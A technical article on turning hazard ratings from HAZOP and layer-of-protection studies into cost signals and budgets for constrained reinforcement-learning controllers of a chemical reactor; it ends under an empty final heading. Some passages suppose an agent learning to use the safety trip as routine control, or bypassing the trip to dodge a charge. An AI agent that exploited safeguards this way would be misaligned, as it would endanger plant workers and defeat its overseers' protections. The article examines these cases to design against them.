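# Turning hazard assessments into numerical cost signals for constrained AI agents

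## Hazard ratings and constrained learners: the basic terms

In a hazard assessment, a safety engineering team lists what can go wrong in a system and rates each item by how bad it would be and how often to expect it. Constrained reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward while keeping a separate running total, the cost, under a limit. Anyone who puts such an agent in charge of dangerous equipment has to convert the assessment's words and ordered levels, such as "severity 4, frequency 2", into a numerical cost for each harmful event and a numerical limit on the total.

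*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) studies controllers for a stirred-tank chemical reactor in which a second reaction becomes significant at 480 kelvin, about 207 °C. That reaction gives off a great deal of heat, which speeds it up further until the cooling system cannot remove the heat fast enough, a condition called thermal runaway. The controller has to hold the tank at a steady state only 5 degrees below this limit. DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, exceeded the limit at least once in each of the paper's two trials, and in one of them, exceeding it many times led to better final performance.

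A few learned controllers are already used outside simulation. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes one that regulates acidity in open photobioreactors and another that controls temperature in an industrial distillation column. Commercial control systems now include AI functions too. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced them as a standard part of the Japanese company's plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026.

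Suppose the reactor's safety team gives its list of rated hazards to the person designing the agent. The list rates vessel rupture at severity 5 and frequency 1. The agent's code has a function that returns the cost of whatever has just happened, and for a rupture it could return the severity (5), the severity times the frequency (5 × 1), or 32 million. All three are possible readings of the same rating, and training with them would produce three different agents.

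### Hazards, severity and frequency

A hazard is a state or condition of a system that can lead to a loss, such as a reactor above 480 K or a tank close to overflowing. The *CHEF Manual* (2020) from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines hazards more narrowly as inherent chemical or physical characteristics that could damage people, property or the environment. It also counts high temperature and stored pressure among them. States matter most for a controller, because an agent can change the temperature but not a solvent's flammability.

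Severity is how bad the loss is if the event happens. Frequency is how often to expect the event, usually per year. The manual illustrates both with a drive to work. Americans averaged two accidents per million vehicle miles in 2008, so at that rate someone who commutes 4,000 miles a year can expect 0.008 accidents a year. Most accidents damage only property, but 28.1% injure someone and 0.6% kill someone, which gives about 0.0022 injury accidents and 0.000048 fatal ones a year. An activity therefore has a different frequency for each consequence, and a frequency means little unless the consequence is named.

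Expected loss is severity, measured in real units, multiplied by frequency. CCPS gives this product in its online glossary as a simplified definition of risk, with the example that one release a year times one fatality per release equals one fatality a year. Similarly, dollars per event times events per year gives dollars per year, which an engineer can add across hazards and compare with other yearly sums. But expected loss is an average, so quite different plants can have the same value. A plant that loses $1,000 a year to small leaks has the same expected loss as one that loses $32 million once in 32,000 years.

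Teams do not do that calculation for most hazards. Instead, they discuss each hazard in a structured review, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), sometimes followed by a layer of protection analysis, and assign it a severity level and a frequency level, each a step on an ordered scale. A risk matrix is a table that gives each pair of levels a risk rating, which may be a score or a colour. The hazard register is the finished list of hazards with their levels and ratings.

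The example matrix in CCPS's manual sets five severity levels against six frequencies, which run from 0.01 down to 0.0000001 per year in tenfold steps. Each severity level is described in terms of harm to people, harm to the environment and financial loss. The financial bands also rise in tenfold steps, from under $50,000 at level 1 to over $50 million at level 5. Colours mark each cell as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and each company decides where the colours go. The manual says, probably rightly, that such broad categories are good enough in many if not most cases for working out how many safeguards a process needs. It does not claim that they are good enough for setting the numerical cost of an event for an optimiser, which is a different task.

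### What the numbers 1 to 5 are

Hazard level numbers look like quantities, but people have long disagreed about whether numbers of this kind are. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, appointed in 1932, spent seven years on whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, and ended without agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) answered that there are four kinds of measurement scale, which differ in how freely one can replace a scale's numbers with others without losing information.

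- On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like the tags on tanks 101 and 102. Any renaming works so long as different things keep different names. One can count the members of a class and find the largest class, and not much else.
- An ordinal scale records rank. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original, so "greater than", medians and percentiles are safe, while sums, differences and averages are not.
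- An interval scale has equal steps and a zero fixed by convention, like Celsius. Differences and averages now mean something. Ratios of readings still do not: 207 °C is not 7.7 times as hot as 27 °C.
- A ratio scale also has a true zero, and the only change it tolerates is a change of unit. Kelvin, dollars and events per year all qualify. Here multiplication and division are legitimate, and 480 K really is 1.6 times 300 K.

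*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), restating Stevens's argument, points out that inches and centimetres are equally good ways to record length, so a statistic should not depend on which unit is used.

Severity levels are ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information, so a comparison of their averages can change with how the levels are numbered. Suppose a plant's north unit has three hazards at severity levels 1, 1 and 5, and its south unit has three at level 2. The north looks worse, with an average of 2.33 against the south's 2. If the five levels are renumbered 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, their order stays the same, but the north's average becomes 3 and the south's becomes 4. The south now looks worse, although nothing in the plant has changed. Comparing medians avoids this problem, since the south's is higher under both numberings, but the median is a poor guide to safety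 here because it ignores the north's level 5 hazard.

Multiplying ordinal ratings has the same problem. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, observes that people who would never multiply the words "high" and "moderate" will multiply the digits that stand for them, and then cannot explain what the product means. Expected loss avoids this problem because both of its factors are measured on ratio scales. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars divides every expected loss by 1,000, so the order of the hazards and the ratios between their expected losses stay the same.

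Not everyone agrees that a scale's type should determine which arithmetic is allowed. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson argue that the current use of Stevens's terms does not take account of the criticisms statisticians made when he proposed them, or of decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself was less strict than some of his followers. He acknowledged that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, saw little good in prohibiting it, and said the error depends on how unequal the steps between levels are.

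Averaging severity ratings seems acceptable for an analyst with a spreadsheet, who can notice a strange result and discard it. A training algorithm doesn't make that check, and it optimises against whatever proportions the numbers have over thousands of runs. The steps between severity levels are also very unequal in money. If levels 1 to 5 start at $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, the step from 4 to 5 is a thousand times the step from 1 to 2.

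### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (such as a reactor's temperature and concentrations), actions (such as adding coolant or reducing feed), and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. In an example from Bloor and colleagues, a reactor at medium temperature gets a high flow of coolant. There is a 90% chance that it cools and a 10% chance that a disturbance keeps it at medium temperature. The agent receives a reward at each step. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

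A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds two things. The cost function *c* gives the agent a number for harm at each step, separate from the reward, and the budget *d* is the upper limit on the expected total of those numbers. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$ is the total reward to expect from following π, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the same expression with the cost *c* in place of the reward *r*. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. In words: throw out every policy whose expected total cost exceeds the budget, and from the rest take the one with the most reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999.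 They also give the general version, with several cost functions and a budget for each.

(A warning about vocabulary. Control engineers often call anything a controller minimises its "cost", energy use and tracking error included, and Bloor and colleagues follow that custom. Here cost means harm and nothing else.)

Kushwaha and colleagues mention two possibilities for the cost *c*, an indicator that the agent has entered an unsafe state and a measure of the damage or risk there. An indicator returns 1 for both a small gas release and a burst vessel, so the only hazard assessment it needs is a list of what counts as unsafe. A measure of damage needs severities on a scale whose values can be added, because the agent's total cost is a sum. An ordinal scale permits stretching the upper levels more than the lower ones, which generally changes which policies stay within budget, whereas multiplying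 every cost and the budget by the same constant does not.

*Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) supports keeping cost separate from reward because a cost budget directly specifies how much long-term risk is acceptable, which a penalty in the reward cannot do. In process control, however, designers mostly handle constraints as penalty terms in the reward, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025).

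*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) provides a clear example. Its controller for a polymerisation reactor earns reward for reducing errors in concentration and temperature, with a bonus near the target. It receives a flat −1,000 when the temperature error passes −50 degrees, which the paper treats as thermal runaway. One runaway therefore cancels out 1,000 units of reward for better tracking. There is no way to tell from the formula whether that is a lot, because nothing in it connects the 1,000 to an injury, a wrecked vessel or a week's lost output.

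Engineers have a more basic complaint about CMDPs, that *J_c* is an average. If an overheated batch has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1 per batch, an agent can overheat one batch in ten indefinitely and stay within budget. Bloor and colleagues consider such limits insufficient for most engineering systems, where a temperature limit has to hold at every step. They are surely right about a limit like 480 K, where a plant would want an automatic trip whatever the agent had learned. An average is more appropriate for rated hazards, because a frequency of 0.0003 fires a year is itself an expected value, not a guarantee that no fire will occur.

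### An invented hazard register

The register below is invented and uses round numbers. Like the CCPS example, it has tenfold bands, but it deals only in money.

| Level | Severity (loss per event) | Frequency (events per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| 2 | $10,000 to $100,000 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 3 | $100,000 to $1M | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 4 | $1M to $10M | 0.01 to 0.1 |
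| 5 | $10M to $100M | 0.1 to 1 |

In real matrices, the top severity level often has no upper limit. Here level 5 has a nominal upper limit of $100 million, because without one it would have no midpoint.

The register contains four hazards. Each loss or frequency figure is the geometric midpoint of its level's band, which is the square root of the product of the band's lower and upper limits. For severity level 1, that is √(1,000 × 10,000), or about $3,200.

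| Hazard | Severity level | Frequency level | Loss per event | Events per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas vent | 1 | 5 | $3,200 | 0.32 | $1,000 |
| Small relief release | 2 | 3 | $32,000 | 0.0032 | $100 |
| Tank overfill with fire | 4 | 2 | $3.2M | 0.00032 | $1,000 |
| Vessel rupture | 5 | 1 | $32M | 0.000032 | $1,000 |

(The last column uses unrounded midpoints, so multiplying 3,200 by 0.32 gives a slightly higher figure.) The geometric midpoint suits tenfold bands because it is the same factor, about 3.16, from either end. The ordinary midpoint is proportionally much nearer the top. For the gas vent, ordinary midpoints would be $5,500 and 0.55 a year, which would triple the expected loss to about $3,000.

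At this plant, gas vents about once every three years, the relief valve opens about once every three centuries, and the vessel ruptures about once every 32,000 years. The rupture rate is slightly lower than the commuter's risk of dying on the road in the CCPS example. It is above the manual's literature range for residual failure of a pressure vessel, 0.0000001 to 0.00001 a year, although a reactor that can run away can burst from causes other than ordinary wear. At any of these rupture rates, neither the plant's records nor an agent's time on the plant will contain a rupture to learn from. The agent can therefore learn to avoid ruptures only from a simulator and the number the designer enters.

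Three of the four hazards have the same expected loss, and the small relief release has a tenth of it. But the common practice of multiplying the two level numbers gives the relief release a 6 and both the gas vent and the vessel rupture a 5. The relief release therefore ranks above two hazards with ten times its expected loss.

### What the designer has to decide

The register lists three numbers for the rupture that could serve as the cost of one event: a severity level of 5, a loss of $32 million, and an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The expected loss is the worst choice. *J_c* is already an expectation, so it accounts for how often ruptures happen under the policy, and a cost that includes their frequency would count it twice. Using the expected loss would also assign the same cost to a burst vessel as to a gas vent.

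If a designer puts all four hazards into one cost function, the agent can offset a higher chance of rupture with fewer vents, at whatever rate the numbers imply. Giving each hazard its own cost function and budget would prevent that trade, but the designer would have to justify four separate limits.

The expected losses in the register add up to $3,100 a year, and the company's management must decide whether to tolerate that much risk. The agent's total may cover a single batch lasting a few hours, in which case a yearly limit must be converted before it can serve as *d*. If *d* is below the expected cost of even the most cautious policy, the problem has no solution.

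## How a process hazard study arrives at its ratings

Before the safety team rated the vessel rupture at severity 5 and frequency 1 in the register, it recorded what could make the reactor overheat, what would happen next and which safeguards should stop it. The frequency rating depends on all of this and on who runs the reactor, so a designer who hands the controls to a learning agent needs the whole record.

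### One row of a HAZOP

Most such records come from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says this is the most common method of its kind worldwide. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the standard guide to it. A team of engineers and operators divides the plant into nodes, such as a vessel or a stretch of pipe, and states how each one should work. It then combines guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse") with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. The team skips meaningless combinations, such as "reverse temperature". Each of the others is a deviation, and the team looks for its causes, traces its consequences and lists the safeguards.

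At the invented plant, the guide word "no" and the quantity "coolant flow" lead to this row:

| Entry | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Node | Reactor and cooling jacket |
| Deviation | No coolant flow |
| Cause | Coolant pump stops for long enough to overheat the reactor |
| Consequence | Temperature passes 480 K, the reaction runs away, the vessel bursts |
| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm, to which an operator responds; automatic trip, which stops the feed and opens a backup water supply |
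| Severity level | 5 |
| Frequency level without the safeguards | 4 |
| Frequency level with the safeguards | 1 |

(A frequency on the line between two levels goes into the lower one. The relief valve gets no credit because it is too small for a runaway.)

The consequence has to be a specific loss. According to an article from AIChE, the institute to which CCPS belongs, many teams make the mistake of stopping at "potential overpressurization", which does not specify how severe the event is. Slight overpressure may only make a joint leak, while a runaway reaction can burst the vessel.

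Multiplying the levels gives a rating of 20 without the safeguards and 5 with them, so a rating is ambiguous unless the team states whether it includes them. Both ratings use the unmitigated consequence, which is the loss if every safeguard fails, and the safeguards lower only the frequency. This convention is common, but it doesn't fit safeguards such as a blast wall, which would reduce the damage from a rupture without making ruptures rarer. A team that credited the wall would record a mitigated consequence, perhaps severity 4. A designer who copied that level for a plant without a wall would set the cost of a rupture ten times too low.

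Team members often disagree about levels. *The Influence of Cognitive and Motivational Biases While Establishing Consensus* (2019) describes one way to settle these disagreements, in which all members vote, discuss the scenario, and vote again. The register holds only the final level, so a unanimous 5 looks the same as a 5 that half the team disputed.

### Layer of protection analysis

Moving the rupture from frequency level 4 to level 1 amounts to claiming that the alarm and the trip together stop 999 overheating events in 1,000. For serious scenarios, teams check such claims with a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method whose popularity grew, according to AIChE, after CCPS published a book on it in 2001. LOPA treats each safeguard as a protection layer with its own probability of failing when needed. Rehail, Zennir and Tchouar (2025), in *An Integrated Approach to Safety Instrumented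 System Lifecycle Management*, write the calculation as

$$f_c = f_{IE} \times \prod_i PFD_i$$

Here $f_{IE}$ is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, $PFD_i$ is the probability that layer *i* fails when it has to act (its probability of failure on demand), and $f_c$ is the resulting yearly frequency of the consequence.

Suppose the coolant pump stops for long enough to matter 0.1 times a year. The operator misses the alarm or reacts too late one time in 10, and the trip fails one time in 100. Then

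0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. That is the very top of frequency level 1, about three times the midpoint in the register. At $32 million per rupture, the expected loss is $3,200 a year. Without the two layers it would be $3.2 million.

The team compares this result with the company's tolerable frequency, which is the highest it accepts for a consequence of that severity. If the company tolerates 0.0001 a year for a level 5 loss, the reactor just passes. *HAZOP Studi dan Penentuan Safety Integrity Level (SIL)* (Baihaqie, 2026), a study of an Indonesian urea plant, used a stricter target of 0.00001 a year for severity level 4. The HAZOP covered 18 nodes, and five critical scenarios went on to LOPA. Four of the five needed more protection than the plant had.

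Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPAs that British fuel storage sites had submitted to the safety regulator after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and often two layers relied on the same level gauge or controller. If the reactor's alarm and trip shared a thermometer that was faulty one time in 100, they would fail together at least that often. The vessel would then burst at least 0.001 times a year, ten times the LOPA's figure.

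### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade automatic trips on a separate ordered scale, the safety integrity level (SIL). It comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and the process industry has its own version, IEC 61511. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure probability:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
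| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The middle column is for functions that have to act at most about once a year, and the right-hand column is for those in frequent or continuous use.

To find the level a trip needs, the team divides the tolerable frequency by the frequency of demands on the trip. For the reactor, this gives a maximum failure probability of 0.0001 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 0.01, which is the most reliable end of SIL 1. But SIL 1 requires only a failure probability below 0.1, and a trip close to that limit would allow almost ten times as many ruptures as the company tolerates. An engineer would therefore ask for SIL 2, or write the 0.01 maximum into the specification.

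Rehail and colleagues studied a trip on a drum at a refinery in Skikda, Algeria. They found by LOPA that the trip needed to meet SIL 2, but its failure probability was 0.021, which meets only SIL 1. They then used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines candidate designs, to adjust the trip's components and test intervals, and reduced the probability to about 0.0006.

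### How far different teams agree

Much of a LOPA rests on someone's judgement or on a published table, so another team could get a different answer. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the most direct test of this, in which seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams had the same documents and the same answers to their questions. Their frequency estimates for the same event differed by up to four orders of magnitude.

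Some of that spread came from trivial differences, such as how many metres of pipe each team had counted. The organisers fixed those inputs and had the teams recalculate, which reduced most of the spreads to one or two orders of magnitude. The highest estimate for how often a pressurised tank would rupture (0.000013 times a year) was still 33 times the lowest (0.0000004). On tenfold bands like the register's, those estimates are two levels apart. For a truck's unloading arm breaking or coming loose, the highest estimate was 14,000 times the lowest. One team had included causes for which no data existed, such as the truck moving by accident, and had guessed their frequencies.

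The teams also differed on severity. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed a break in 40% of the roof. Their estimates of how far a concentration lethal to 1% of people would spread ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

The order of the hazards was more stable. Six teams estimated frequencies numerically, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely event. Four of them ranked the failure of a ship's unloading arm as the most likely. The seventh team only counted how many independent failures each event required. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely events and the ship's arm among the least likely, close to the reverse of the others' order. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting barriers ignores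 how good each barrier is.

Agreement on how hazards rank is reassuring for a team deciding which to fix first, but it is less useful for setting an agent's budget, which requires the frequencies themselves.

Teams can also list different hazards. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared HAZOPs of two processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. By contrast, all seven ammonia teams found the most important events. A missing hazard is serious for an agent because the agent receives no cost signal for an event that nobody listed.

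Evidence from outside the chemical industry is similar. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, ten accident investigators assessed the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events for a large European airline. Their agreement was low to moderate.

Close agreement can also mislead. In the 15 fuel storage LOPAs, the probability of ignition ranged from 0.03 to 0.9, and some of that variation must reflect real differences between the sites. Yet in nine of the 15, the failure probability of the first layer was exactly 0.19. That is the chance that the gauge, the operator or both fail when each has a 0.1 probability of failure. Chambers and colleagues found that companies usually took both 0.1 values from the standard, without evidence from the site. The matching figures probably reflect a shared table more than similar equipment.

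Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research on expert forecasts and concluded that expert judgement may deserve special weight, but only for well-understood local mechanisms. Whether a particular valve will stick seems to qualify. The yearly frequency of a vessel rupture probably does not. They also note that experts who disagree cannot all be accurate: when estimates for one tank differ 33-fold, at least one is wrong by a factor of more than five. (Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, does without likelihood estimates altogether.)

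### What a bare rating leaves out

A designer who receives only "severity 5, frequency 1" can't tell whether the rupture comes from overheating or from a quite different cause with the same ratings. For example, cracks missed by inspectors could burst the vessel during normal running 0.00005 times a year, with no safeguard to prevent it. An agent can do little about a crack, but it has a lot of influence over how often the reactor overheats. Runaways are rare at this plant only because two layers stop nearly all of them. If neither layer worked, ruptures from overheating would be a thousand times as frequent.

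The designer can price a rupture at $32 million from the rating alone, because that requires only the severity. For anything else, the designer has to go back to the HAZOP row. The designer needs the cause listed there to know that the simulator should include pump failures, and the safeguards to work out what the simulated plant should do after the pump stops and which protection layers the frequency already includes.

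### A frequency estimated for a different operator

The LOPA's initiating frequency of 0.1 a year applies to the reactor as its present operators run it. Suppose they keep it at 460 K. The pump stops about five times a year, usually for a minute or two, and only one stop in 50 lasts long enough to overheat the reactor from that temperature. An agent that earns more reward at higher temperatures might settle at 475 K, the margin the YANN reactor study set for its controllers. At that temperature, every stop overheats the reactor. The initiating frequency rises to 5 a year and the rupture frequency to 5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years, even though the pump, alarm and trip are the same.

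A clean safety record can hide this kind of dependence on people. AIChE's *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* describes a team that reviewed a flammable liquid tank farm and found the high-high level alarms set at 99% of tank height, so a tank could overflow before an operator had time to act. The plant had avoided overfills only because of a single administrative safeguard, which its staff carried out. An agent that took over the filling would not carry out that safeguard unless someone built it in, and the plant's record would not show that it was needed.

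An agent can also cause hazards in new ways. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, discusses scenarios with several initiating events, where a team can apply LOPA to each event. The agent's own actions belong among these events, but a team working before training does not yet know what they will be. Daida (2026), in *Rethinking Industrial Resiliency*, makes a related criticism about cyberattacks, which is that HAZOP and LOPA typically start from mechanical failures and human errors. A learned policy that finds a harmful sequence of valve movements also falls outside those two categories.

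The designer can estimate the initiating frequency again after training by running the finished policy in the simulator and counting how often it overheats the reactor. If the count is too high, they have to change the costs or the budget and train again.

### Charging for losses or for demands

LOPA also assumes that the layers are independent of the cause. Pumps satisfy this assumption because they break down equally often whether or not the reactor has a trip. An agent may not satisfy it, because training favours whatever earns the most reward in the simulated plant, and if that plant has a trip, the agent can learn to rely on it.

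For example, running the reactor very hot might earn an extra $14,000 a week but cause a trip at the end of each week that loses $6,000 of output. Suppose the agent's only cost is $32 million for a rupture, and the simulated trip always works. No rupture occurs in training, so the agent gains $8,000 a week by using the trip as its normal means of control.

The real trip can fail. This example assumes that it develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year and that engineers test it yearly. A fault then lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time, which gives the 0.01. With a demand every week, the vessel bursts within about a week of any fault, before a test can find it. Ruptures therefore occur almost as often as hidden faults, at 0.02 a year, or 200 times the LOPA's figure. The right-hand column of the SIL table measures the rate of hidden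 faults, which here is 2.3 per million hours, or SIL 1. The alarm no longer helps, because it now sounds every week and the operators rely on the trip instead.

The designer could instead charge the agent each time the reactor reaches the temperature at which the trip has to act. This is a precursor cost, meaning a charge for a measurable condition that comes before a loss. A suitable amount is the loss multiplied by the probability that the trip fails, 0.01 × $32 million, or $320,000 per demand. The two methods compare as follows:

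| How the reactor runs | Demands on the trip per year | Ruptures per year | Yearly cost at $32M per rupture | Yearly cost at $320,000 per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the LOPA assumed | 0.01 | 0.0001 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| At 475 K | 0.5 | 0.005 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| With a trip every week | 50 | 0.02 | $640,000 | $16M |

The rupture costs in this table require a simulator in which the trip can fail, because with a perfect trip they would all be zero.

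Even with a realistic trip, an agent would learn slowly from ruptures. At the LOPA's rates, a thousand simulated years contain about ten demands on the trip and most likely no rupture. Penalising each demand instead gives the same average penalty in smaller and far more frequent amounts. This overstates the danger of weekly trips by a factor of 25, because the penalty is calculated for rare demands, but the error discourages the behaviour the designer wants to prevent.

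The charge is only as accurate as the failure probability used to calculate it. If the trip actually fails three times in 100, $320,000 is a third of what the charge should be. The designer also has to choose between the two methods or split the amount between them, because charging in full for both demands and ruptures counts the same expected loss twice.

The charge for a demand should depend on the reactor's temperature, not on whether the trip activates. Otherwise a false alarm would incur the same charge as a real emergency, and an agent able to bypass the trip could do so to avoid the charge. A shutdown that the agent starts before the temperature reaches the trip point should not incur the charge, because charging for it would give the agent less reason to stop the reactor while stopping it is still easy.

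## What a cost and a budget mean to the learner

Suppose the designer charges the reactor's agent $320,000 for each demand on the trip. Whether this changes the agent's behaviour also depends on the reward for running hotter and the budget on total cost. Most methods balance all three with a multiplier that changes during training.

### How training uses the cost

The usual approach borrows Lagrange's method for optimisation under a limit. Instead of maximising reward subject to $J_c \le d$, the algorithm maximises

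$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price in units of reward per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, then estimates the policy's expected cost and changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where η is a small step size. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use this update. While the policy is over budget, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When the policy is under budget, λ falls, and if it reaches zero, cost no longer affects the policy at all.

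For example, suppose the reactor earns an extra $50,000 a year at 475 K compared with 460 K. Its expected rupture cost is $160,000 a year at 475 K and $3,200 at 460 K, and the budget is $3,200. With λ at zero, the agent runs the reactor at 475 K and goes $156,800 over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 50,000/156,800, or about 0.32, the penalty exceeds the extra earnings and the agent cools the reactor to 460 K.

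Management may want to know the final value of λ before it approves the budget. If reward and cost are both in dollars, λ = 1 means a dollar of expected harm counts as much as a dollar of lost output. If training ends with λ at 40, the plant is giving up about $40 of output to avoid the last $1 of expected loss.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that an adjustable penalty kept agents within budget more reliably than a fixed one. They tested both on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. An algorithm that subtracted cost from reward at a fixed rate finished within budget in 12 of the 24 cases. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with an adjustable rate, λ, did so in 23, although its rewards were low.

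λ reacts late because it rises only after the policy has gone over budget. Belouadah and colleagues describe policies that behave unsafely while λ is small and too cautiously once it has grown large, with training swinging between the two. In the CRAX task where a humanoid robot must stay below a speed limit, three of the four methods whose training the paper tracked went over budget during training, though all four finished within it. The budget limits the harm done by the finished policy but not the harm done while learning it, which is a good reason to train in a simulator.

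Only proportions matter in this arrangement, so entering every cost and the budget in thousands of dollars instead of dollars just makes λ settle 1,000 times higher. (The step size does need attention. With the same η, multiplying costs and budget by *k* makes the penalty adjust *k*² times as fast, so costs in the tens of millions can make training unstable.)

Relabelling the costs unevenly can change which policies are within budget, even when the severity levels stay in the same order. Suppose a gas vent costs 1 and a tank fire costs 4, matching their severity levels, and the budget is 4 per decade. A policy that causes five vents a decade costs 5, which is over budget. If the designer multiplies all the costs and the budget by 10, the policy is still over, at 50 against 40. But squaring each incident's cost and the budget raises the fire and the budget to 16 and leaves the five vents at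 5, which is within budget. One fire now counts as much as 16 vents instead of 4, and an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either ratio.

### Severity in the cost, frequency from the agent

For a list of hazards, expected total cost (ignoring discounting) is

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_i N_i(\pi)\, C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the charge for one event of type *i* and $N_i(\pi)$ is how many such events to expect under the policy π. That second factor is the frequency, which comes from what the agent does and how the plant responds, so the charge $C_i$ should carry severity alone.

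Setting an event's cost to its risk matrix score, severity level times frequency level, counts frequency twice, just as using the expected loss would. A gas vent and a vessel rupture would both cost 5. Suppose the agent finds a way to run the reactor that prevents one vent per century but causes one extra rupture per century. The agent's total cost would not change, but the plant's expected loss would rise by about $320,000 a year.

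This mistake also makes safeguards counterproductive. Based on the HAZOP team's levels, the rupture had a rating of 20 before the team credited the alarm and the trip, and 5 afterwards. An agent trained on the lower rating would incur a quarter of the cost for a burst vessel, even though neither safeguard makes the burst less severe.

Some probabilities do belong in a cost. The charge of $320,000 per demand includes the 0.01 chance that the trip fails. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) takes a similar approach to structures that deteriorate over time. Its risk for each time step is the probability of moving into each damaged state multiplied by the loss there. These probabilities give the chance of a loss once the agent has reached the situation where the cost applies. How often the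 agent reaches that situation depends on its behaviour, so the frequency is counted only once.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou also separate losses that occur once, when a structure fails, from losses that continue until someone restores it. A designer can easily confuse the two in code. If the cost function returns $32 million on every step in which the vessel is burst, one day of one-minute steps adds up to about $46 billion. Suppose $12 million of the $32 million is lost production during a 60-day rebuild. The designer should then charge $20 million on the step when the vessel bursts and about $139 for each minute until the reactor restarts. If the simulation ends at the rupture, the designer should charge the whole $32 million on that last step.

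### When expected cost is a probability

A designer who cares about only one kind of event can do without dollars. Let the agent pay 1 on the step when the vessel bursts and 0 on every other step, and make the burst state absorbing, which means that the simulation never leaves it. Every run then has a total cost of either 1 or 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] = 1 \times P(\text{rupture}) + 0 \times P(\text{no rupture}) = P(\text{rupture})$$

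and a budget of 0.001 means a chance of at most one in a thousand that the vessel bursts during the run.

Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process*, plan when a drone should meet a ground vehicle to recharge. Wind and other disturbances make the drone's energy use uncertain. The drone incurs a cost of 1 when it enters an out-of-charge state, then moves permanently to a terminal state. Because it can incur this cost only once, the limit on expected cost is a limit on the probability of running out of charge in flight. The planner minimises travel time within that limit.

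The equation does not hold if the agent incurs the cost on every step it spends in the failed state, or if it can leave that state and fail again. It also does not hold with discounting, because a rupture at step *t* then counts as γᵗ instead of 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, and one step a minute, a rupture after 100 minutes counts as 0.37, and one after a full day counts as about half a millionth. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou therefore set γ to 1 when they want to limit the probability that a structure fails during its operating life.

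### From a tolerable frequency to a budget

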